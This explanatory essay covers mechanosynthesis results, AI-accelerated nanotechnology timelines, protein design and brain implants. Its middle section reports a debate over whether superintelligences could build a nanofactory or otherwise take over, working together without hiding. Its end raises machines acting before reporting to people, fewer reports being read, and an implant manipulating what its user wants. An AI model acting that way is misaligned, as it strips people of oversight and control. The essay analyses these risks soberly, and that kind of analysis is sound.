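6. At some depth, the outer carbon atom bonds to one of the silicon atoms. As the surfaces separate again, the bond between carbon and germanium snaps. The free end of the carbon pair then swings across the trough and bonds to the other silicon atom.
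7. The operator moves to a fresh molecule and uses it to inspect the result.

Electricity prepares the site and the tool, but mechanical movement alone transfers the carbon. The hydrogen result suggests that movement could do the second step too.

Cowie and colleagues repeated the procedure to place nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms, in the shape of an X. They also pressed a new carbon pair onto one already in place, forming a chain of four carbon atoms that nobody had reported on silicon before. To measure reliability, they counted the results at each stage of building two such chains side by side.

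| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70% chance of completing the eight-carbon structure without a mistake. The last rate is the least certain because it comes from only 32 attempts, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 93%. Crowding may explain some of the failures at that stage. The tool sometimes produced a particular wrong structure, perhaps because the new carbon joined the neighboring finished chain. The most common other mistake was pulling off a nearby hydrogen atom, which happened in nine of the 351 attempts.

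The experiment is also relevant to titotal's doubt about the old simulations. The team calculated that carbon's bond to germanium was slightly stronger than its bond to silicon (5.20 electronvolts against 5.14), so a simple comparison would predict that the tool would keep its carbon, but it nearly always released it. This shows that a tool can reliably leave its carbon behind even when a comparison of bond strengths suggests that it shouldn't. It doesn't show that the later simulation was right, because diamond is a different surface.

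### How they know what they made

The microscope records where electrons flow, so it can't directly identify a carbon atom. Cowie and colleagues used several clues to infer what they had made. The tool produced a different kind of image after losing its carbon, the new feature looked like a simulation of a carbon pair, and it didn't match any known defect in silicon.

They also had a reference for what a carbon pair looks like, from another method. In *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026) made the same pairs on bare silicon by using electrons to strip the hydrogen from two simple gases. Researchers can't choose where a pair goes with that method, because the gas molecules land at random.

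The evidence for the four-carbon chain is weaker than the evidence for the pairs. Nobody has made the chain another way, and a dark line in the simulated image is missing from the real one, which the researchers attribute to the microscope's limited resolution. Their reading is still likely, because they calculate that any other arrangement of the four atoms would have considerably more energy.

All these results, including the comparison with gases, come from CBN, which has filed patents on the method and treats the data behind its June 2026 paper as proprietary. *Mechanosynthesis*, an assessment in the cryonics publication Biostasis, welcomes the results but lists independent replication among the things still to come. The lack of replication matters more for the exact success rates than for the basic idea, because other groups had already moved single atoms by force. Cowie and colleagues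 cite a 2003 experiment, published the same year as Smalley's last letter, in which Oyabu and colleagues manipulated chosen atoms one at a time by gently pressing a microscope tip into a surface. A 2023 paper by Bothra and colleagues described transferring single gold atoms with a reactive carbon tool.

### Sticky fingers on bare silicon

In June 2026 the company published weaker results in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026). On silicon without the hydrogen coating, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, or about 54%. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. The researchers could rarely complete more than about five steps in a row as planned.

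This is very close to what Smalley meant by sticky fingers. The tool and the surface bound the carbon with nearly equal strength, and when the carbon's bond to the surface held, the tool sometimes pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. On the coated surface, this seems to have happened only once in 351 attempts. Cowie and colleagues conclude that preparing the site matters as much as choosing the tool.

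Blue and colleagues then made use of the fault by designing a tool to remove silicon. They replaced the germanium atom in the cage with a carbon atom, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs so that the molecule had fewer ways to land. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 attempts at 77 kelvin, and it never left carbon behind. The researchers credit the replacement of the single atom, but they also shortened the legs, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

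A laboratory can cool the microscope to 77 kelvin with liquid nitrogen, which is much cheaper than liquid helium. The team used the new tool to cut an L-shaped trench by removing about ten atoms. Sometimes a single pull loosened two silicon atoms and left one stranded on the surface. The researchers could see the stray atom and remove it with another tool, a first, simple kind of error correction.

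### From eighteen atoms to a million

A 93% success rate is excellent for a new reaction but far too low for manufacturing. If each step works 93% of the time, the chance of completing 100 steps without a fault is 0.93 to the power of 100, which is about 0.07%, or one attempt in 1,400.

In general, if each step fails with probability p, the chance of n faultless steps is

(1 − p)ⁿ

which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. For an even chance of a perfect product, p must be about 0.69 divided by n. The table applies this to objects of different sizes, on the assumption that each step adds two atoms, as CBN's tool does.

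| Object | Atoms | Steps | Failure rate for an even chance of perfection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBN's X | 18 | 9 | 1 in 13 |
| The smaller published design for a molecular arm | 2,596 | 1,298 | 1 in 1,900 |
| A device of a million atoms | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1 in 720,000 |
| Freitas's smallest plausible replicator | 70,000,000 | 35,000,000 | 1 in 50 million |

CBN's tool fails about once in 15 attempts to place a single pair, which is just good enough for the X. A million-atom device would need a failure rate almost 50,000 times lower, even though it would be a cube of diamond only about 18 nanometres wide.

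The perfect scores for removing silicon come from too few attempts to show that anyone is near that standard. When a process works 163 times out of 163, statisticians can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 2% of the time. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 720,000 attempts, the company would need more than two million attempts without a failure.

These figures are too strict if machines can fix their mistakes or work in spite of them. Drexler expected designers to include spare parts so that a few faults would do no harm. CBN can already inspect every step, but inspection helps only if mistakes can be undone. So far the company has demonstrated such corrections for stray silicon atoms. Removing a carbon pair bonded in the wrong place would probably require a different tool.

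The necessary speed is just as far off. A single tool would have to make almost six transfers a second to place half a million carbon pairs in a day. An operator now may need several approaches for one transfer and takes an image after each. If each transfer took ten minutes in all, building the device would take nine and a half years of continuous work, compared with half a second at the million operations a second that Drexler expected.

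Even that wouldn't be enough for a nanofactory, which would have to make objects people can hold. GiveWell lists Drexler's target as a kilogram in under 10,000 seconds (just under three hours). A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each arm placed a million atoms a second, the factory would need about five million billion arms.

### Smalley's list so far

The experiments support Drexler on the central point of the 2003 debate. A machine can hold a reactive piece of a molecule, carry it to a chosen place in a vacuum and form the intended strong bond, with no fingers, enzymes or water. It succeeds often enough for a second operation to build on the first. Smalley said the fat and sticky fingers problems were fundamental and unavoidable, but for these reactions he was wrong. Biostasis calls them design problems. That seems fair, though such a problem spoiled nearly half the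 attempts to place carbon on bare silicon.

Smalley's remark about a very short list has held up better. CBN's list has four entries: removing hydrogen from silicon, removing silicon from silicon, adding a carbon pair to silicon, and adding a carbon pair to another carbon pair. The list could grow quickly. According to Biostasis, the company's conference abstracts describe work on carbon groups that carry hydrogen. These groups have two different ends, so the operator will have to control which way round they go. But even a much longer list of reactions on silicon might not carry over to diamond, the material in most designs for nanofactories and replicators. CBN has made progress on silicon, which Moriarty found manageable, but his difficulties with diamond remain.

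No one has built a solid part this way either. The carbon structures are one layer deep, and each atom in the four-carbon chain has only two neighbours. In diamond, each carbon atom bonds to four others, which makes it stiff. To build a gear or a molecular arm, a machine would have to add carbon above and beside carbon already in place, and reach into corners where a tool might touch the wrong atom. The success rate falls when two short chains stand side by side, which suggests that this will be difficult.

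Running many tools at once raises a different problem. CBN scatters its molecules thinly because each one produces its own image of the workpiece, and the images blur together when the molecules are too close. But a factory would need tools packed side by side in known positions, working without an operator to choose and check them. In the Nanofactory Collaboration's simulations, tools could also destroy one another on contact.

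Self-copying is even further away. Chemists make the tool molecules in flasks by ordinary methods, and each molecule can deliver its carbon only once. To reload a used tool, the machine would have to attach a new carbon pair to the germanium atom, and none of the four reactions does that. To copy itself, it would also have to build the cage, the legs and the equipment that moves the workpiece. People currently build that equipment, a microscope in a vacuum chamber cooled with liquid helium.

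## How far AI could shorten the road to a nanofactory

In September 2023, before CBN had published its experiments, titotal guessed that people would need at least 60 years to build a nanofactory at the rate research was going, if they ever managed it. The nanotechnology version of the AI extinction argument requires a superintelligence to cut that time to a few years or less. How much it could cut depends on what slows the research. A superintelligence wouldn't run short of ideas, and it might get more computers to simulate molecules, but it couldn't make bacteria grow faster just by thinking faster.

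### A million superintelligences and a contaminated sample

titotal expected AI to help with parts of the job, such as sorting microscope images and positioning atoms. He did not expect theory to replace experiment. Physicists can't solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for large groups of atoms, and a good approximate simulation can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. An AI learning the board game Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute. In a laboratory, people have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain the equipment and work out why the last attempt failed. titotal's example was a labmate called Bob who has been contaminating the samples by accident.

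Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who then worked at OpenAI, replied in the comments that what mattered was whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory in a few years, not how fast human research was moving. If they needed ten years, he thought, they would probably find a better way to take over.

He proposed a thought experiment in which a galactic empire of superintelligences works on the problem for a million years. Both men agreed that it would almost certainly succeed if the machine was possible. If so, the amount of thought, computing and experiment needed lies somewhere between what people have tried so far and what a galaxy could supply. Kokotajlo argued that a reasonable estimate of that amount should span many powers of ten. A million superintelligences would cover several of them, so they would have a fair chance of reaching the amount needed.

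| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Is a self-copying nanofactory made of diamond-like material possible? | About 80% | 0 to 10% |
| Is a self-copying machine of any material possible? | 95%, for one far more powerful and programmable than ordinary life | Over 95%, for one more impressive than bacteria and viruses |
| Would a million superintelligences build a powerful nanofactory-like device within a few years? | About 50%, and about 5% for a diamond-like one | Probably not (no figure given) |

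The widest gap in the table is over diamond-like material, but it matters least because neither man thought a powerful machine had to be made of it. They may agree less about other materials than they appear to. Another commenter pointed out that the main attraction of diamond is its stiffness. A machine without that stiffness would work more like a cell. Its molecules would drift into place, some steps would fail, and it would need other machines to repair and recycle its parts. titotal's 95% might therefore cover little more than a very good engineered microbe.

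Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up his 50%, and said that as far as he could tell, titotal had made up his numbers too. They disagreed mainly about how quickly AIs could get laboratory work done. titotal argued that AIs would move at a human pace if they relied on people to run experiments. To do without people, they would first need a specialised automated laboratory, which people would have to help build, probably over more than a few years. Kokotajlo answered that people would do only the physical work while the AIs made every decision, and that a cooperative nation might build the automated laboratory in a year or two. He was assuming that the AIs worked together and didn't need to hide. titotal doubted that the AIs would cooperate with each other, and thought somebody in the cooperating nation would tip off the rest of the world.

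If AI made the decisions and people only did the physical work, that would save all the time people now spend deciding what to do. Pumping down a vacuum chamber would still take as long as it does now, and so would a chemist's work making a new tool molecule.

### What more thought can replace

Yudkowsky and Soares side with Kokotajlo and see this kind of engineering as mostly a matter of thought. They defend this view in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, where they first concede that experiments do impose a limit. Suppose a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, which makes it only two and a half times faster overall, and even a much faster car couldn't cut it below the hour spent in the shop.

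A clever enough AI, they argue, would also shorten the time spent on experiments. It might find the answer in old data. It might replace one slow test with many quick, rough ones, or run several tests together and separate the results afterwards. It might order one bacterium with the genes to make a hundred drugs instead of ordering the drugs from a laboratory. It could skip a test by building a device that would work whichever of its ten best guesses was right.

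Good experimenters already do several of these things, so the question is how much more an AI could gain from them. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as an example of people attacking a bottleneck. The project was planned for fifteen years and finished two years early, with most of the mapping done in the last two years using better methods and equipment. These sped up the mapping greatly, but the whole project took only 13% less time than planned. An AI might have invented the better equipment at the start, though it would still have had to get somebody to build it.

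Their other example is Einstein. His general theory of relativity already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, so careful thinkers didn't need to wait for astronomers to test it during the 1919 eclipse. But Einstein was looking for an unknown law, while chemists already know the laws that govern their atoms. They struggle to work out what those laws imply for hundreds of atoms at once, so an AI would have to find better approximations.

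Simulation can do more for some steps than for others. Drexler says that ordinary molecular dynamics software, which calculates how atoms push and pull on one another, can easily model the moving parts of a nanoscale machine. This is plausible for a gear or a bearing, in which no bonds form or break. Mechanosynthesis is harder to simulate because small errors can change the result. CBN calculates that carbon bonds almost equally strongly to the tool and to coated silicon. The standard quantum approximations often err by more than the difference between the two. AI can help by learning from thousands of slow calculations to make fast predictions, but those predictions will repeat the errors in the calculations unless someone corrects them with measurements.

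Other failures never appear in a simulation because nobody thinks to include them. Moriarty's group could have perfectly simulated the reaction they hoped to perform on diamond and still learned nothing about the trouble they had with the microscope tip.

### Proteins that bind

An AI might do without the microscope by starting with protein machines and using them to build tougher ones, an approach Drexler proposed in 1981. Proteins fold themselves into shape, and a test tube holds an enormous number of them.

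In a recent essay, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler writes that protein design proved possible but remarkably difficult for forty years, until deep learning removed the obstacle. He says the chain of developments ahead "remains long", running from systems of working proteins through several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck in those stages too, with AI setting the pace, but he gives no dates. This puts him closer to Yudkowsky than to titotal on what limits the work.

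AI has changed the start of the chain. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes proteins designed by a general-purpose language model instead of a program built for biology. The company gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and asked for small proteins that would attach to a marked spot on each. GPT-6.2 wrote code to generate the small proteins' shapes. A specialised program then proposed amino acid sequences that would fold into those shapes, and other specialised programs helped choose which to test.

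OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 proteins designed by GPT-6, and 35 of them (11%) bound to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). One target had eighteen hits and another had only one. The model did better when it redesigned the binding loops of known antibodies, and 128 of those 182 versions bound. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, stressed that key stages still need specialised systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*.

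An 11% success rate is enough for a designer, because a laboratory can test hundreds of candidates side by side and often only one has to work. Mechanosynthesis, however, requires thousands of steps to succeed in a row.

But a protein that binds only needs to fit its target and stay there. The parts of a molecular assembly line would have to grip, move, let go at the right moment and repeat the cycle, and they would need a source of energy to do it.

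### Proteins that react and proteins that walk

Enzymes come closer to machinery because they change the molecules they grip. Researchers from the University of Washington, the Institute for Protein Design and ETH Zurich used RFdiffusion2, a specialised AI program, to design enzymes that split molecules using a zinc ion. *ИИ впервые спроектировал работающие ферменты с нуля* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports their results. The researchers made 96 designs and found a good one, then made 96 more and found three that were better. One version catalysed up to 1.5 reactions a second. Engineers usually improve a designed enzyme through many cycles of mutation and selection, but these needed none.

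This is good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view, since better design replaced a long series of experiments. But the enzymes are far slower than the molecular arms Drexler imagined, and they cut molecules apart in water instead of placing atoms where a builder wants them. *From Algorithms to Assets*, a 2026 review of AI in drug discovery, notes that enzymes designed with RFdiffusion2 remain less efficient than natural ones.

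Movement is harder still. In 2022, a team led from the University of Washington designed proteins that assembled themselves into a tiny axle and rotor. *Researchers take a step toward creating an axle-rotor nanomachine* (2022) explains that the team's electron microscope took only still pictures, so nobody could tell whether the rotors turned. AI could have quickly designed many more rotors, but that would not have shown whether they turned.

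Nilsson, Robertson and colleagues (2026) went further in *Clocked stepping of an artificial protein walker along a DNA track*, with a three-legged protein called Tumbleweed. Each foot is a natural protein that grips a particular DNA sequence only when a certain small molecule is in the water. The researchers pumped in two of the three small molecules at a time, so two feet held on. When they changed the pair, one foot let go and the free foot took hold further along, moving the protein 16 nanometres. They changed the solution every seven seconds, and individual proteins took up to eleven steps before falling off.

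The Tumbleweed foot that the researchers tracked was on the wrong site about 35% of the time. Their model predicts an average speed of 1.2 nanometres a second on a long track. That is faster than most walkers made of DNA, which move at between a hundredth of a nanometre and one nanometre a second. But kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells, can take 200 steps a second, about 1,400 times Tumbleweed's stepping rate, and it doesn't need anyone to change the water around it. In Technology Networks' *Lab-Built Protein Motor Mimics Motion of Cellular Machinery*, Heiner Linke, who led the work, compares Tumbleweed to a one-year-old who can take a few steps while holding someone's hand.

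Nilsson and colleagues used AI to help model Tumbleweed's shape, but they built the machine from parts that biologists already understood, because designing a protein that moves in the right way is still too difficult. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, a 2026 review, also lists designing and predicting motion as a major challenge. AI has learned shapes from a huge collection of known protein structures, nearly all of them static. Data on how proteins move are much scarcer, and someone would have to collect more or simulate the motion well enough to make up for the shortage.

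Even with a good protein motor, most of the steps in Drexler's chain would remain. titotal asked why a wobbly biological machine should hold a reactive tool better than a microscope under precise computer control, and how the machine would stop two tools from sticking together. Proteins might let huge numbers of machines work in parallel, but he is right that this alone wouldn't solve the chemical problems.

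### Laboratories without Bob

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. Protein research suits this approach because robots can handle hundreds of small liquid samples at once. Ai, Arnold and colleagues (2026), in *Protein engineering*, report that robotics now allows screening on a scale that was inconceivable when the field began in the 1980s. They believe the field is entering a golden age, but still count screening and the design of useful functions among its main difficulties.

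General-purpose AI has also started to contribute to laboratory work. In December 2025, Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reported OpenAI's first demonstration of this. It added that AI had advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology depends on real laboratory work.

Robots would replace Bob and could work all night, but they would still have to wait for the biology. To make Tumbleweed, Nilsson and colleagues grew bacteria for 20 hours after switching on the gene, left the protein overnight while an enzyme trimmed it, and gave the two halves 16 hours to join. This took about two days before anyone could measure anything. Labs could cut some of that time, for example by making proteins in cell extracts, which takes hours, instead of in living bacteria.

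Mechanosynthesis is harder to automate on a large scale. A plate of 96 protein samples takes little more work to handle than a plate of ten, but every extra experiment like CBN's needs time on a very cold microscope in a high vacuum. Much of the operator's work is repetitive, and software could probably take it over. But running thousands of these experiments at once would require building thousands of microscopes.

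### Months or decades

A simple model makes it easier to see what titotal and Kokotajlo were really disagreeing about. Some experiments can run side by side. Others have to wait, because nobody can design them until an earlier result comes in. The total time is roughly

T = max(D, E/k) × (d + h)

D is the length of the longest chain of experiments in which each depends on the one before. E is the total number of experiments and k is how many can run at once, so running them all takes at least E/k rounds. The number of rounds is the larger of D and E/k. Each round takes d days in the laboratory and h days of thought.

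Suppose developing a nanofactory takes 100,000 experiments, and the longest chain of experiments that each depend on the one before is 1,000. Nobody knows the real figures, and these only show how the answer changes. Suppose also that 100 experiments can run at once, each round takes a week, and people then need three weeks to interpret the results and plan the next.

| Assumptions | Rounds | Days per round | Total time |
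|---|---|---|---|
| People do the thinking | 1,000 | 28 | 77 years |
| An AI does the thinking, 10,000 times faster | 1,000 | 7 | 19 years |
| The AI also runs 10,000 experiments at once | 1,000 | 7 | 19 years |
| It also cuts each round to a day | 1,000 | 1 | 2.7 years |
| Rounds still take a week, but better predictions shorten the chain tenfold | 100 | 7 | 1.9 years |
| Rounds take a day and the chain is ten times shorter | 100 | 1 | 100 days |
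| Rounds take a week and unexpected problems triple the chain | 3,000 | 7 | 57 years |

In the second row, thinking 10,000 times faster cuts three weeks of planning to about three minutes, but, as with the shopping trip, the whole project speeds up only fourfold. Running experiments in parallel helps enormously up to a point, since a single apparatus would need 1,900 years to do them all. Once 100 apparatuses are running, adding more doesn't help, because some experiments can't start until earlier ones finish.

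Whether the work takes months or decades therefore depends mainly on the length of that chain and the time each link takes. The zinc enzymes took two rounds, which is very encouraging evidence that good design can shorten the chain. Tumbleweed, a walking protein, took much longer. Members of the team published the concept in 2009, seventeen years before they showed it walking. Much of that time probably went on other projects and the search for funding, so it is a poor measure of how long an AI would need, but the protein still took more than two rounds.

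The model also leaves out the time to build the laboratory. Kokotajlo thought this would take perhaps a year or two, and titotal thought it would take longer. To finish within months, an AI would need short rounds, a short chain and thousands of suitable instruments already in place. A few years looks possible if the AI's predictions are very good. Yudkowsky's 2008 guess of a week looks much too short, because even at a day per round it allows only seven rounds, and Drexler expects several generations of devices between the first proteins and the end of the chain.

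### If nanotechnology is secondary

Drexler no longer treats nanotechnology as central. He writes in the same essay that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary." He expects advances in robotics, manufacturing and automated research to make large, complicated projects far easier, broadly as nanofactories would. He tells readers they can set nanotechnology aside for most purposes.

If Drexler is right, the case for fearing a superintelligence depends little on nanobots. An AI that could run thousands of automated laboratories and direct the factories that equip them would already be very powerful, whatever the laboratories produced. For the same reason, titotal's doubts about diamond offer only limited comfort. They do count against the idea that an AI could go from a few mail-order proteins to a finished nanofactory before anyone noticed, because people could notice the large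 programme of experiments needed in between.

Drexler's view also poses a problem for people who are optimistic about merging with machines. Many of the benefits they expect from nanotechnology, such as cheap goods and better medicine, might come from AI and ordinary robots, without putting anything in the brain. Kurzweil's nanorobots, by contrast, would require the same long series of experiments as the nanofactory.

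## Whether linking brains to computers would keep people in control

Kurzweil's nanorobots depend on experiments that mostly haven't begun, but surgeons can already connect a living brain to a computer. The case for merging with machines assumes that a person joined to one would still control what they do together. People with brain implants provide the first real evidence on whether that assumption is right.

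### Implants in late 2026

Neuralink says it has worked with more than 30 participants, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). On 25 November the company announced that American regulators had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage test of whether the device works and is safe. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement.

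The implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. A robot inserts them into the motor cortex, a region that helps control movement. An electrode can pick up signals from more than one neuron, but the brain has 84 million neurons for every electrode.

To move a cursor, the user tries to move a hand, and software learns which patterns of brain activity go with which movements. The patterns change over time, so participants used to spend an average of 55 minutes a week retraining the software. Neuralink then trained an AI on more than 50,000 hours of their recordings, and some participants now need about ten minutes a week, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026).

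Engineers measure cursor control in bits per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. In the usual test, the user selects one target after another on a grid, and the score is

B = log₂(N − 1) × (c − w) / t

N is the number of squares, c and w are the numbers of correct and wrong selections, and t is the time in seconds. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct selection is worth 9.8 bits. Neuralink's record is 11.32 bits a second, which on that grid would mean about 69 correct selections a minute. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), the company puts the average for an able-bodied person with a mouse at 8 to 10 bits a second, so the best users do about as well as able-bodied people with a mouse. However, Chip.pl warns that laboratories use different tasks and that the record comes from Neuralink's own report.

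Implants can also turn attempted speech into text. One Neuralink participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with an error rate of 5.8%, according to an article on the Russian site iXBT, *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). An academic trial reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). That system passes its output through a language model that predicts likely text, so the machine already has some influence over which word comes out when the brain signal is unclear.

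All these devices read from the brain. Neuralink's planned vision implant, Blindsight, would write to it, through a chip with 1,680 stimulation channels according to Neurotech Reports. It was still waiting for regulatory approval in January 2026, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants* (2026). Medical devices have written to the nervous system for decades. Cochlear implants stimulate the hearing nerve, and some epilepsy implants detect the start of a seizure and send a pulse of current to stop it. But stopping a seizure is far simpler than putting a thought into someone's brain. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), an essay published by MIT, predicts great benefits from devices that both read and write, but it argues only for medically supervised ones and leaves out "speculative enhancement".

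Other companies hope to avoid electrodes. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, plans to use ultrasound and raised $252 million in its first funding round, partly from OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*. Subsense, the inhaled-nanoparticle company that Kurzweil advises, has separate programmes for stimulating neurons and for reading them, but it was still preclinical in September 2026.

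### Emulation is further behind

In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, about a five-hundredth of the mouse's brain, with roughly 500 million synapses.

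A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but it shows much less about how strongly each connection acts, how learning changes it, or what hormones do to the whole network, so it falls short of an emulation. Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, in 1986, but by 2025 nobody had used it to build a simulation that could do everything the worm does.

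Shiu and colleagues (2024) had more success simulating part of a fly's behaviour in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They connected very simple model neurons according to the FlyWire map, and the simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a fly feed when it tastes sugar. It is encouraging that such a crude model made useful predictions. But people who upload themselves will want to keep their memories, which may depend on the details that Shiu's team left out.

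### Ten bits a second

Musk wrote on 30 October 2026 that the output of Telepathy, Neuralink's first product, would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years", as El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports. He argues for merging with machines because an AI will bypass people if it has to wait for them to type. A faster link helps only if people have much more to communicate than they can say or type.

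Research by two Caltech neuroscientists gives reasons to doubt that linking brains to computers would keep people in control. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second, enough to pick one action out of about a thousand. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the total is about 10 bits a second. Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded gives a similar figure. The cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. According to The Transmitter, Tommy Cherry, an American teenager, memorised a cube and solved it blindfolded in 12.78 seconds. If he spent about five and a half of those seconds looking at it, he took in about 12 bits a second.

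Their figure counts only differences that affect the result. Pressing a key harder doesn't change the text, so it adds nothing. By the same method, Neuralink's 75 words a minute comes to about 6 bits a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) repeats Zheng and Meister's half-joking suggestion that typing through a Neuralink with a vast number of channels might be about as fast as making a phone call.

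People take in far more information through their senses than they put out. Each of the six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can pass on about 270 bits a second, according to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, which explains how Zheng and Meister reached their figure for sensory input. Most of that information never gets far into the brain. The table combines these figures with estimates from the 2015 review *The restless brain* and from *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026).

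| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Colour-sensitive cells in one eye | About 1.6 billion |
| Nerve fibres leaving the eye | 1 million to 10 million |
| Visual signals arriving in the cortex | About 10,000 |
| Reading | 28 to 45 |
| Speech | About 35 |
| Neuralink's cursor record | 11.32 |
| Human behaviour overall, by Zheng and Meister's estimate | About 10 |

Other researchers dispute the figure of 10, and the estimate for speech is more than three times as high. But the disagreement hardly affects Musk's argument, because a link that carried a million bits a second would be tens of thousands of times faster than its user by any of these estimates.

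Supporters of faster links can reply that Zheng and Meister measured what people do, and that much more goes on inside them. While a typist types, her brain also keeps her upright, processes sounds in the room and considers words she never uses. Electrodes can pick up some of this activity. The implant company Paradromics reports reading more than 200 bits a second in tests on sheep. It played sounds to the animals and identified the sounds from their brain activity, so the figure measures how much the device can read, not how much a sheep could choose to send.

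Jiang accepts that people may have a faster inner stream of plans or meanings, and treats its size as an open question. The difficulty is working out which parts of the stream the person means to express. People can think of a word and then choose a better one, and they often prepare an action and then cancel it. A signal becomes something the person has said only when they select and confirm it, which they can do only as fast as their attention allows. Jiang compares a high-bandwidth implant to a side-channel probe, a way of learning a device's secrets by watching its internal workings instead of its output. Much of the extra bandwidth would therefore let an AI find out more about people without letting people tell it much more.

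Ten bits a second might still be enough to control an AI, just as a captain can steer a large ship with a few words. But then people could direct the AI by talking to it and wouldn't need the implant. If ten bits a second isn't enough, a faster connection won't help, because the limit is the person's attention.

Neuralink's newest feature also needs very little information from the brain. A participant who can't move or speak can think "Hey Neuralink" and describe a task, and Musk's AI, Grok, then takes over the computer and carries it out. This gives a paralysed person much more control over their life, but their relationship with Grok is the same as that of anyone who types it a request.

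### The slower half of a merged mind

Bostrom was sceptical about brain-computer interfaces in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Implant surgery can cause bleeding and infection, and he cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, attention and memory. A paralysed person may reasonably take such risks, but he thought healthy people could get most of the same benefits from a screen and keyboard. Their eyes already send the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and a large area of cortex has evolved to interpret that information.

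He also argued that sending more data into the brain wouldn't make anyone think faster unless the parts that interpret the data improved too, and those parts make up almost the whole brain. An engineer who could build a replacement for all of them would have built a human-level AI, which could run on a computer outside the body without any surgery.

The main objection is that competition would push people to give up control, because they decide more slowly than machines. Suppose the machine part of a merged mind reaches a decision in a thousandth of a second, and the human part needs half a second to approve it. Together they make about two decisions a second, while the machine alone could make a thousand. In a stock market or a war, a merged mind that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't. So even if the machine never disobeyed them, people would have a reason to let it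 act first and report later, and then to read fewer of the reports.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues that people will not merge with AI "by default". Surgeons could implant swords and guns in people's arms, he notes, but nobody wants them to. Similarly, a calculator implanted in the brain would not be much better than a handheld one. He says a true merger would mean rewiring every part of the brain until it was unclear in what sense the brain was still yours.

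Alexander also argues from chess. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects a similar period for AI in general, and expects it to be over by the time anyone can merge with a machine.

The comparison with tools is the weaker of his two arguments. People do join themselves to machines when the machine replaces something they have lost. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, many more have pacemakers, and Neuralink's participants all fit this pattern. These examples are still consistent with his view that healthy people won't bother.

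The chess argument is harder to answer. Once a program finds better moves than its human partner, the partner has nothing left to contribute. But chess is unusual in having a fixed goal. Elsewhere, somebody has to choose the goal, and a person could do that while leaving every decision about how to reach it to the machine. That would be real control, as long as the person understood enough to notice if the machine had started pursuing a different goal. People who try to supervise a separate AI have the same problem, and an implant doesn't obviously make it easier.

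Another reply is that the brain and the machine could learn together. Bostrom considered the possibility that a brain with a permanent implant would gradually learn to exchange information with it. If the machine began almost blank and spent years learning from the same pleasures, pains and mistakes as the brain, its habits might form around the person's aims. This is the most promising answer to the objection, but the AIs that would make a merger worthwhile are already trained on other people's writing in a company's data centre. A machine that started blank and learned at human speed would share far more with its owner, but it would be far less capable. It might also learn to win the person's approval instead of serving their aims, and if it could send signals to the brain, it might do so by changing what the person wanted.

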